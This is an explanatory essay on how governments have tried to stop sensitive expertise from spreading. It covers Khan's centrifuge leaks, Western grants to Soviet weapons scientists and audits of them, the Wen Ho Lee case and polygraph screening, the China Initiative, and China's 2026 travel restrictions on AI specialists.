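Pakistan's first centrifuge was based on a Urenco design called CNOR. Around 1985 Pakistan switched to another Urenco design, the G-2, according to the weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2006). Khan's suppliers could then offer both types abroad. In 2004 Khan admitted to selling enrichment technology to other countries (Breivik and Toft, 2007, *The A.Q. Khan network*).

The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya first received parts for at least 220 of the older centrifuges. From 2000 it ordered parts for 10,000 of a newer type, with rotors of very strong steel instead of aluminium. Iran had about 920 of the older type when it declared them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Khan also supplied North Korea.

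Pakistan needed years to make the stolen plans work, but Khan's customers could buy parts and advice from people who had already solved many of the problems. Even so, Libya never built a working enrichment plant and gave up its programme in 2003.

### Why Urenco was hard to guard

The treaty that governed Urenco required all three governments to approve access by outsiders, but Britain and West Germany depended on the Dutch to tell them that an outsider had applied. The United States had similarly relied on an ally when it accepted Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs.

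Khan worked for FDO, a laboratory that was part of Werkspoor Amsterdam, a private contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, according to an extract from David Albright's book about the affair, published by Simon & Schuster. Urenco was thus several steps removed from the laboratory. In June 1979 British ministers answered questions in parliament about how Urenco supervised security at outside laboratories (Hansard, 1979).

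Urenco was combining Dutch, German and British technology, so its engineers had to share designs across borders and read one another's papers. Khan's language skills made him useful. At Los Alamos, Groves could decide which scientists from Chicago might discuss which subjects. No single official had that kind of authority over Urenco, a business with three national partners.

Dutch officials also assumed that anyone with a clearance could see centrifuge designs, but *Part 1* points out that vetting for secret work and rules against spreading nuclear technology had different aims. A Cold War investigator would have looked mainly for ties to the Soviet bloc, and Khan, who was educated in Europe, had no obvious link to Moscow.

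Still, FDO could have prevented much of the damage by applying the need-to-know rule. It had employed Khan to improve metal components, a job that did not require access to the whole design. The multinational structure made this failure more likely and harder for the other partners to notice.

### Paying Soviet experts to stay

By one estimate, 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists were working at Soviet weapons institutes when the country collapsed. Many then lost their jobs or much of their pay. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber studied what happened to them. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which summarizes their work, reports that Russian state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving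 for North Korea.

That year the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. In 1993 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a similar centre in Kyiv. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as a precedent in their draft treaty on superintelligence.

The centres paid weapons scientists for civilian research on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how this worked. Scientists submitted proposals through their own governments, and American officials checked the proposals for scientific merit and possible military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also launch several warheads. At least half of a team normally had to be senior weapons scientists. The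 centres paid these scientists $20 to $22 a day, directly into their bank accounts, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

By March 2001 donors had provided $328.5 million for projects at the two centres, nearly half of it from the United States. About 21,000 senior scientists had taken part, so the funding came to less than $16,000 each over roughly seven years, and it also had to cover equipment and the pay of junior colleagues. Demand exceeded the budget. Before one meeting, American officials reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow centre, judged 92 suitable and funded 31.

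Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan. The Ukrainian centre has spent over $470 million on nearly 2,400 projects in three decades, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). It approved $16.2 million for 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Ukrainian centre and 65 other international organisations. The European Union remains a donor to the centre.

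The US Department of Energy ran two further programmes. From 1994 its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention paid scientists and tried to turn their research into businesses with American partners. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, begun in 1998, was meant to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities. Russian officials thought those cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs.

The United States also invited some of the experts to emigrate, about forty years after American officials had kept Qian Xuesen from leaving because of what he knew. In the *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*, Congress offered permanent residence to weapons experts from the former Soviet Union who did not yet have a job in the United States. The law originally allowed 750 visas, not counting spouses and children, and about 300 were unused when it expired in 1996.

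Congress reopened the scheme in 2002 for four years and raised the limit to 950. The new regulation, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005), took effect only 16 months before the scheme ended. The agency argued that the United States would be safer if it used these scientists' skills instead of leaving them to hostile governments. Even if every visa had gone to a senior weapons scientist, the scheme could have reached only about 3 per cent of that group.

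### What the auditors found

The science centres paid for only part of a scientist's time. In 2000, three-quarters of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on that work. GAO found that the centres' staff and auditors could not check what the scientists did on other days, and had to give institutes at least 20 days' notice of an inspection. The agreements did not forbid the scientists to continue weapons research for Russia. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry had submitted no proposals, so American officials had no access to their staff.

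Much of the Department of Energy's money was spent in the United States. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that only 37 per cent of the $63.5 million spent on the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union, and most of the rest to the department's own laboratories. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) found that the Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million by the end of 2000, about 70 per cent of it in the United States. The initiative employed about 370 people, many of them part-time, and most of the scientists it paid were still doing weapons work. It ended in 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired.

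A later audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 of the department's projects. Of these people, 54 per cent had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. About 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later and so were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department claimed to have created 2,790 lasting jobs, but it had not checked the figures. One institute credited with 350 jobs told the auditors that it had employed 160 people, mostly part-time.

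Secrecy made it hard to choose the right people. Russia refused to provide scientists' CVs, and three officials from American national laboratories told GAO that Russian law prohibited them from asking about the scientists' backgrounds. Projects also changed staff after approval. One listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152.

Some of these findings are worse than others. Russia already had nuclear weapons, so a scientist who divided his time between a grant and a Russian weapons laboratory was not working for a new nuclear state. Senior officials at Livermore pointed out that older colleagues could teach younger staff weapons skills, which was a possible justification for paying the younger staff too. But institutes used the money to recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West, and it was not meant for that. By 2007 a senior Russian nuclear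 official considered the programme unnecessary because the economy had recovered.

### The survey of Russian scientists

The audits could show who received money but not whether the money had stopped anyone from leaving. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to find out by surveying 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. About one in five said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Those who had done weapons-related research were about as willing as those who had not.

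Ball said in a lecture that the results showed "the programs work". Of the scientists with Western grants, 12 per cent would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of the others. (With two groups of equal size, these figures imply an overall share of 18 or 19 per cent, less than the 21 per cent that Ball also gave, so they may come from different calculations.)

The grants may not explain all of the difference between the groups. Scientists with Western friends or a dislike of those governments were perhaps more likely to seek a grant, and good scientists had a better chance of getting one and more reason to stay. Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would have helped, but the published percentages combine rejected applicants with people who never applied. The State Department also paid for the survey, through the programme that Ball and Gerber were evaluating.

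The survey missed the scientists who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the closed nuclear cities, would not let the researchers into its institutes. The question was also about moving to one of the four countries to work in the respondent's own field, which need not have involved weapons. Many who said they would consider moving would probably never have gone.

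*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) concluded that few Russian weapons experts had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories for other trades. Schweitzer had been the first director of the Moscow centre, and some sales may have escaped notice. According to American officials cited in GAO's *Biological Weapons*, Iran and other countries had tried harder since 1997 to obtain expertise from former Soviet biological institutes. *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (Schiller, 2019) found evidence that Russian engineers had worked directly on North Korean missiles. It relied largely on launches, photographs and design similarities, which cannot show how many engineers went or whether the Russian government approved.

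### Danilenko in Iran

In November 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a way to detonate high explosives for an implosion bomb. It did not name him, but *The Washington Post* identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian who had worked at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two main Soviet weapons design laboratories. According to the agency's account, quoted on the blog Phronesisaical (2011), he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help produce nanodiamonds, which are tiny diamonds formed by detonating certain explosives and used in polishes and lubricants. He also lectured on explosion physics.

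Danilenko denied helping Iran build a bomb. "I understand absolutely nothing in nuclear physics," he told RFE/RL, but he did not deny that his Soviet work had been highly classified or that he had lectured to Iranians on detonation. He had worked for a private nanodiamond company before going to Iran, according to a Russian newspaper report translated by Worldcrunch. Porter (2011) argued in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* that Danilenko had studied only nanodiamonds throughout his career.

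Gorwitz disputes this in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns*, using Danilenko's own publications, which show that in almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70 he helped develop explosions that converge on a centre and instruments to measure them. Both are important for implosion bombs. The two descriptions of his career are easier to reconcile than they seem, because researchers at Chelyabinsk-70 discovered how to make nanodiamonds while experimenting with explosives in the 1960s.

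The IAEA also suspected Iran of testing explosives in a steel chamber at Parchin, an Iranian military site, and some reports linked Danilenko to the chamber's construction. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, told Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) that such tests take place outdoors and that the chamber was unimportant. His objection weakens one part of the case against Danilenko but does not address the lectures.

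Israel later seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that Iran had completed almost two-thirds of its work on an explosive device for such a bomb by around 2002, and that at least one former member of the Soviet nuclear programme had helped. The institute was not neutral when it read the archive, because it had publicly accused Danilenko in 2011. Danilenko probably taught Iranian engineers something useful for a bomb, but it is still uncertain whether he knew what they wanted it for.

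### Payment or restriction

Nobody can tell how much the payments helped keep the number of known cases small, because Russia also kept its nuclear cities closed and limited foreign travel by people who knew secrets. Many scientists also had families in Russia or did not want to work for a dictatorship. The evidence suggests that grants made some scientists less willing to go, but nobody has measured the effect well.

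Payment works best on people who would leave because they need money. It would probably not have stopped Khan, who gave up a job in Amsterdam to work for his own country, but better control over documents might have stopped him. A grant might have kept Danilenko in Ukraine, but the centre in Kyiv began funding projects only in 1995, the year before he went to Iran. A travel ban would have required Ukraine to recognise that a contract to make nanodiamonds could help with a bomb, and to keep restricting his travel years after he had left weapons work.

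Restrictions also work only if a state is able and willing to enforce them. Russia could stop missile specialists at an airport in 1992, but it could not pay many of its scientists on time, and foreign governments could not order them to stay. The science centres gave Western officials regular contact with scientists they would otherwise hardly have known. However, the centres could not supervise these scientists full-time, and their grants could help weapons institutes survive.

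Both methods affect many people who were never going to leave. If the survey was roughly right, about four in five of the scientists covered by a ban on working in the four countries would not have considered working there anyway. Grants were just as imprecise, but an unnecessary grant still paid for civilian research. Most of the scientists surveyed still approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, though it is unclear how many expected the controls to apply to themselves.

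## Wen Ho Lee and the search for spies at the American weapons laboratories

In the 1990s, American officials began to suspect that China had a spy in the American weapons laboratories. Chinese nuclear tests early in the decade suggested that China was developing smaller warheads. In 1995 someone gave the CIA a 1988 Chinese document containing secret details of the W88, a compact American warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, for reasons that remain unclear. A panel of weapons designers judged that China had obtained some classified information about the warhead, but it was not the panel's job to find out who had supplied it.

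The suspicions became public in March 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen information on seven types of American warhead, and President Clinton asked a panel led by former senator Warren Rudman to review security at the laboratories. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Findings* (1999) concluded that the Department of Energy had the worst record on secrecy that the panel's members had ever encountered. Studies going back 25 years had identified the same weaknesses. Officials had learned to wait out each reform, which was easy because the department had had nine secretaries in 22 years. The panel thought the guards and fences were mostly good, and worried more about staff vetting, computer security and counterintelligence.

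The panel also criticized the public alarm and thought both Congress and the administration had exaggerated. It found "plausible inferences" of espionage in most cases but no proof, and thought the damage might be impossible to measure. It wanted the laboratories to keep receiving foreign scientists, some of whom had made almost irreplaceable contributions.

### How investigators settled on Lee

The Department of Energy began looking for the source of the W88 leak in September 1995. The federal prosecutor Randy Bellows later reviewed the case for the Justice Department, and a chapter of his review, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, describes how the search narrowed. Two investigators looked for people who had both worked with W88 information and travelled to China. At Los Alamos they found 70 employees who had been to China, a smaller number of whom also had access to the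 warhead's design. They spent two weeks reviewing records there and two more at Livermore. They did not examine the department's headquarters or the Sandia laboratory, which does the engineering for warheads, although staff at both had relevant information.

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen, worked in X Division, the Los Alamos group that designs nuclear weapons. There were good reasons to investigate him, which Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh later gave to the Senate in their *Statement for the Record* (2000). In 1982 Lee contacted a man suspected of spying and offered to help him find out who had reported him. Lee denied this to the FBI until agents showed that they had proof. In 1994 he met a senior foreign weapons designer who was visiting the United States, and the two clearly knew each other, although Lee had never reported an earlier meeting. He had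 also been to China twice and met nuclear scientists there.

The inquiry's final report, which the FBI received in May 1996, described Lee as the only person identified with the opportunity, motivation and legitimate access to leak the information. Bellows found this unjustified. Other people had the same access and had been to China, and the suggested motive, that Lee wanted to impress Chinese officials, could have applied to any spy. The report also overstated what the panel of weapons designers had concluded, so the FBI ignored places that could have been the source of a smaller leak. An FBI supervisor who read the report two years later called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects. Until then the FBI had investigated only Lee and his wife.

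Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, said that investigators had picked Lee because he was Chinese American. An early plan had proposed starting with citizens of Chinese heritage, on the grounds that China preferred to recruit them. Bellows found that nobody had carried out this part of the plan and that Lee's name had come up repeatedly because of his earlier contacts. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, considered his treatment of the bias charge the weakest part of the review because he did not seem to have interviewed the people who made it. That criticism may be mistaken, since the published chapter cites an interview with someone, whose name is blacked out, who complained about the list of suspects. Bellows makes a good case that Lee's own conduct first drew attention to him. He is less convincing on why the other suspects were dropped,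 since he found no legitimate reason for removing one of them from the final report.

The FBI then neglected its investigation of Lee, its only suspect. The Attorney General's Review Team, which Bellows led, found that the FBI's Albuquerque office gave the case the lowest priority of all its foreign intelligence work for long periods. Agents could have searched Lee's computer files in 1996 or earlier, but did not, partly because of bad legal advice. At first the FBI wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets so that he would not realise he was under investigation. In August 1997 Freeh told the Department of Energy to disregard this concern, but the department left Lee's access in place until December 1998.

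### What Lee had copied

The FBI searched Lee's office in March 1999, with his consent, and found a list of files that led investigators to a different offence from the one they were investigating. In 1993 and 1994 Lee had moved the equivalent of 400,000 pages of weapons data from the secure computer network at Los Alamos to an open one. To do so, he had to type a command that marked each file as unclassified. He then copied the files to portable tapes on a colleague's computer outside X Division. In 1997, while the FBI was investigating him, he made another tape with newer data. Reno and Freeh said the work took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

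Lee had also removed the secrecy markings from three documents. After the laboratory barred him from X Division in December 1998, he tried 18 times to get in, once at 3:30 in the morning on Christmas Eve. He began deleting the files from the open network three days after an FBI interview. Seven of the tapes were missing.

A senior Los Alamos scientist testified that in the wrong hands the tapes could "change the global strategic balance". Defence experts replied that much of the material was already public, though they had not examined the tapes. Lee said he had wanted backup copies in case he lost his files, which would explain why he made tapes but not why he removed the markings or copied the data outside X Division. But the government never produced evidence that he had given a tape to anyone, and it never charged anybody with passing the W88 information to China.

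### The prosecution and the apology

The *New York Times* reported the investigation on 6 March 1999. FBI agents questioned Lee the next day and reminded him that the Rosenbergs had been executed, a remark Reno and Freeh conceded was inappropriate. Los Alamos dismissed him on 8 March, according to the Congressional Record (2000).

In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, 39 of which were under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. Judge James Parker refused him bail after officials testified that the missing tapes put the country in extreme danger. The jail held Lee in solitary confinement, at first for all but one hour a week, when he could see his family. Reno and Freeh said the restrictions were meant only to keep him from passing on secrets through other people. They also said that on more than 90 days he had spent part of the day outside the jail with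 his lawyers, in a secure room the government had built for them.

The case weakened in August 2000, when the lead FBI agent admitted that he had misstated what Lee told the colleague whose computer Lee had used. Judge Parker ordered Lee's release, but an appeals court delayed it. Lee's lawyers were asking for government records to support a claim that prosecutors had singled him out because of his race. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Groups Support Dr. Wen Ho Lee Legal Defense* backed the request but took no position on whether the claim was true.

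The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that on 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count, unlawfully keeping a tape of defence information, and the government dropped the other 58. Sentencing guidelines suggested 37 to 41 months in prison. Under the plea agreement, Lee was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served and promised to answer questions about the tapes under oath. Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and that the length of his confinement was not unjust. But he called the conditions "demeaning" and "unnecessarily punitive", said that the executive branch had led him astray when he denied bail, and apologized to Lee.

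Parker could not understand why officials who had called Lee too dangerous to release were now letting him go without restrictions. Reno and Freeh answered that finding the tapes mattered more than a longer sentence, and that even a conviction on every count would not have made Lee talk. They also feared having to reveal weapons secrets at a trial, because Parker had sided early on with the defence over classified evidence. These are reasonable grounds for accepting the plea, but they do not explain why the government had charged Lee with crimes that were punishable by life in prison and required proof that he meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

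Just before the hearing, Lee revealed that he had made copies of the tapes. He said he had thrown them all away, and the FBI searched a landfill without finding them. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press.

### New rules at the laboratories

The scandal led to much stricter security, including routine polygraph screening, which the Department of Energy had never used before. A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner interprets the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department began in March 1999 by testing about 800 people in its most sensitive programmes. That autumn Congress extended the tests to 13,000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson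 thought 800 was enough. Congress expanded the programme again the next year, and estimates of the number covered eventually passed 20,000.

Congress also required background checks on visitors from countries it considered sensitive, such as China and Russia. These rules affected people who did no secret work. Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose research was unclassified, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* that one foreign scientist had left his group because he no longer felt comfortable there. Thompson had also withdrawn a job offer to a researcher he had spent almost a year trying to recruit, and a project with Russian scientists had been postponed indefinitely.

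Asian American staff had particular reason to feel under suspicion. Early in 2000, two academic organisations urged Asian American scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. A Los Alamos manager said the boycott made it much harder for the laboratory to hire them, according to CBS News.

Other hiring problems are harder to attribute to security. Fleck (2000), in *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting*, reported that the Sandia laboratory had hired fewer than 100 people that year, down from more than 400 the year before. Sandia blamed its budget, and its recruiters were also competing with technology companies offering stock options at the height of the dot-com boom. But a Sandia vice president said that polygraphs, travel restrictions and spy scandals had significantly damaged morale.

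The stricter rules did not prevent another lapse. In May 2000 staff at Los Alamos noticed that two computer drives containing weapons data were missing from a vault. They did not tell senior managers for more than three weeks, and the drives turned up behind a photocopier in June. Baker and Hamilton (2000) investigated for the government, and their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, called the affair's effect on morale and productivity "devastating". Some rules were impractical, and at times staff could not run a program for longer than they could go without a toilet break. Baker and Hamilton also found that fear of prosecution was making employees less candid with security inspectors. They recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report mistakes without expecting undue punishment.

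### The arithmetic of screening for spies

Lee's case shows how uncertain polygraph results can be. In December 1998 an examiner working for the Department of Energy told the FBI that Lee had passed. FBI specialists looked at the same charts several weeks later and judged his answer about espionage inconclusive at best. The FBI then gave him its own test and concluded that he was being deceptive.

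Even a more reliable test would have trouble finding spies, because there are so few of them. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, illustrates the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- *N*, the number of people tested (10,000)
- *S*, the number of spies among them (10)
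- *h*, the share of spies whom the test flags
- *f*, the share of innocent people whom the test flags

The test catches *h* × *S* spies and produces *f* × (*N* − *S*) false positives. The share of flagged people who are guilty is therefore:

*hS* / (*hS* + *f*(*N* − *S*))

An examiner can make the test more sensitive by treating weaker reactions as signs of lying. Suppose it then flags 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of innocent people. It catches 8 spies but also flags 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy.

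A stricter threshold flags only people with strong reactions. In the council's example, this reduces the false positives to 39, about 0.4 per cent of the innocent, but the test catches only 2 of the 10 spies. About one in 20 of those who fail is a spy. The middle row of the table is an estimate that assumes the scores of spies and innocent people form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
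|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Middle (estimate) | 5 | 5 | about 350 | 1.4% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge such a test. The strict version classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but an employer who skipped the test and trusted everyone would be right about 99.9 per cent of them. Passing the strict test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, since it lowers the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

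No choice of threshold solves the problem, because the innocent outnumber the spies by 999 to 1. A test that caught 8 spies with only 8 false positives would have to flag only about one innocent person in 1,250, instead of the one in six in the example. The National Research Council's example assumes a more accurate test than the council believed the polygraph to be, and it does not allow for spies who train to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, passed two polygraph tests during that time.

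Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can often follow up a positive result with a more accurate test. Investigators have no such test for spying, so they have to look into each person who fails, and may find no evidence of guilt or innocence. The council also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Both could have applied to Asian American staff at Los Alamos after 1999.

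The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the department to rely on when screening employees. It granted that the tests might deter some spies and lead others to confess, as long as people believed the tests worked. In 2006 the department began requiring a specific reason to test most staff, which reduced the number covered to between 2,000 and 2,500, although it kept some random tests.

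### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Some of the cases involved real spies. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. But prosecutors also pursued university scientists, mostly for failing to tell American funding agencies about jobs or grants in China. Hiding a Chinese grant can be a crime, but it is weak evidence of spying, because far more scientists had connections to China than spied for it.

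The department never published a full list of cases. MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021 and counted 77 cases against 148 people, of whom 130 were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Forty defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial, so this figure does not measure how many were innocent.

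The cases against academics went badly for the government. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024. The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent. He had lied about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme. He was sentenced to two days in prison, which he had already served, and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

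The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who oversaw national security cases, said he had found no sign of bias by prosecutors, but that grouping the cases under this name had created a harmful perception of bias. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive the programme under another name, but the bill did not become law.

The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 university scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. They reported in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the survey followed two years of anti-Asian harassment during the pandemic.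 But 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so hostility to the United States cannot explain the results.

Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent. Departures increased by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began. But they had already been rising as Chinese universities offered better pay and laboratories, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years of data. The initiative probably added to the departures, but these figures cannot show by how much.

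A study by the economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of such investigations. It examined a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of American medical research, to find scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. It compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China to those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, although the agency investigated only a small fraction of them.

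## China's travel restrictions on AI specialists

While American investigators were looking for scientists who might be helping China, the Chinese government was trying to stop its own experts from taking their skills abroad. It had long controlled foreign travel by officials and state scientists. During 2026 it extended the controls to leading AI staff at private companies, and then to some of their families. The controls are meant to keep these experts building AI in China, not to halt AI development.

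A published Chinese regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, lets officials ban certain people from leaving the country. Separately, selected AI specialists must reportedly get permission before they travel abroad. Most of what is publicly known about this permission system comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg News. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's first story.

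### Controls before 2026

China already limited travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. The limits sometimes covered their families too, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. State-owned companies are known to hold their senior executives' passports, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint. These rules applied to particular posts, whereas the Soviet Union had required everyone to get permission to leave.

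The closest model for the AI controls may be the rare-earth industry, which produces metals used in magnets and electronics. In June 2025 Chinese state media reported that many senior executives had resigned from state-owned producers and that foreign recruiters were pursuing the industry's veterans. Asia Times (2026) describes the measures then tried in parts of the country. Authorities barred these staff from working for similar companies abroad for three years after leaving their jobs. Employees in key posts had to tell the Communist Party organisation in advance if their children planned to study abroad, and relatives of core staff had to apply well before travelling. Companies also put digital watermarks in internal documents, which set off an alert if a document turned up overseas.

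### The Manus affair

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The startup behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Singapore is a popular destination for Chinese companies that want to distance themselves from their country of origin (Fortune, 2026). In December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for $2 billion and that the startup would end its operations in China. Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

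In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders to a meeting in Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country.

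In late April, the commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase, as The Next Web reported in *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. In June, early investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent were planning to buy Manus back for the same price. The startup was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By early September, Manus was operating independently again under its founders, TechNode reported in *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

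The American government kept Qian Xuesen in the country because of what he knew. Chinese officials cited the review of the sale as their reason for keeping the Manus founders in China, but the effect was similar. Meta was presumably buying the founders' skills as well as their software, so keeping them in China would have made the purchase less valuable even before the commission cancelled it. Moving the company's headquarters did not protect the founders, because they went back to Beijing when officials called them.

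### Permission to travel

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun restricting overseas travel by people who did advanced AI work at private firms such as the internet company Alibaba and the startup DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), these people now needed approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. The agencies had told a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives about the requirement.

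Officials reportedly choose people by how important they seem to the country, not only by seniority, so they can include a young engineer with a rare skill and leave out a vice president without one. This also makes it hard for researchers to predict whether the rules will apply to them, since a successful project might be enough to put someone on the list. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear how many people the list covered or which jobs officials might add.

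Accounts differ on whether private companies are holding employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that private companies are asking top engineers and researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek. The Bloomberg report on ThePrint says that state-owned companies hold passports, and describes only travel restrictions at private firms. Both could be true if some private employers hold passports to enforce the approval rule, but the evidence for the rule is stronger than the evidence that private employers hold passports.

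### The September regulation

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841, which the government published on 31 July. Most of its 19 articles cover matters unrelated to AI, including warnings about dangerous destinations, false visa applications and the agencies that help people with travel documents. Article 4 contains the important clause for technology workers. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the clause applies to citizens who violate export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The commerce ministry and other central government departments can forbid them to leave the country, and immigration officers enforce the decision.

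Some news reports made this power sound broader than it is. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) described exit bans on "those deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security, but the clause also requires a violation. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The clause is still fairly loose, because the danger need only be possible and no court has to find that anyone broke a rule.

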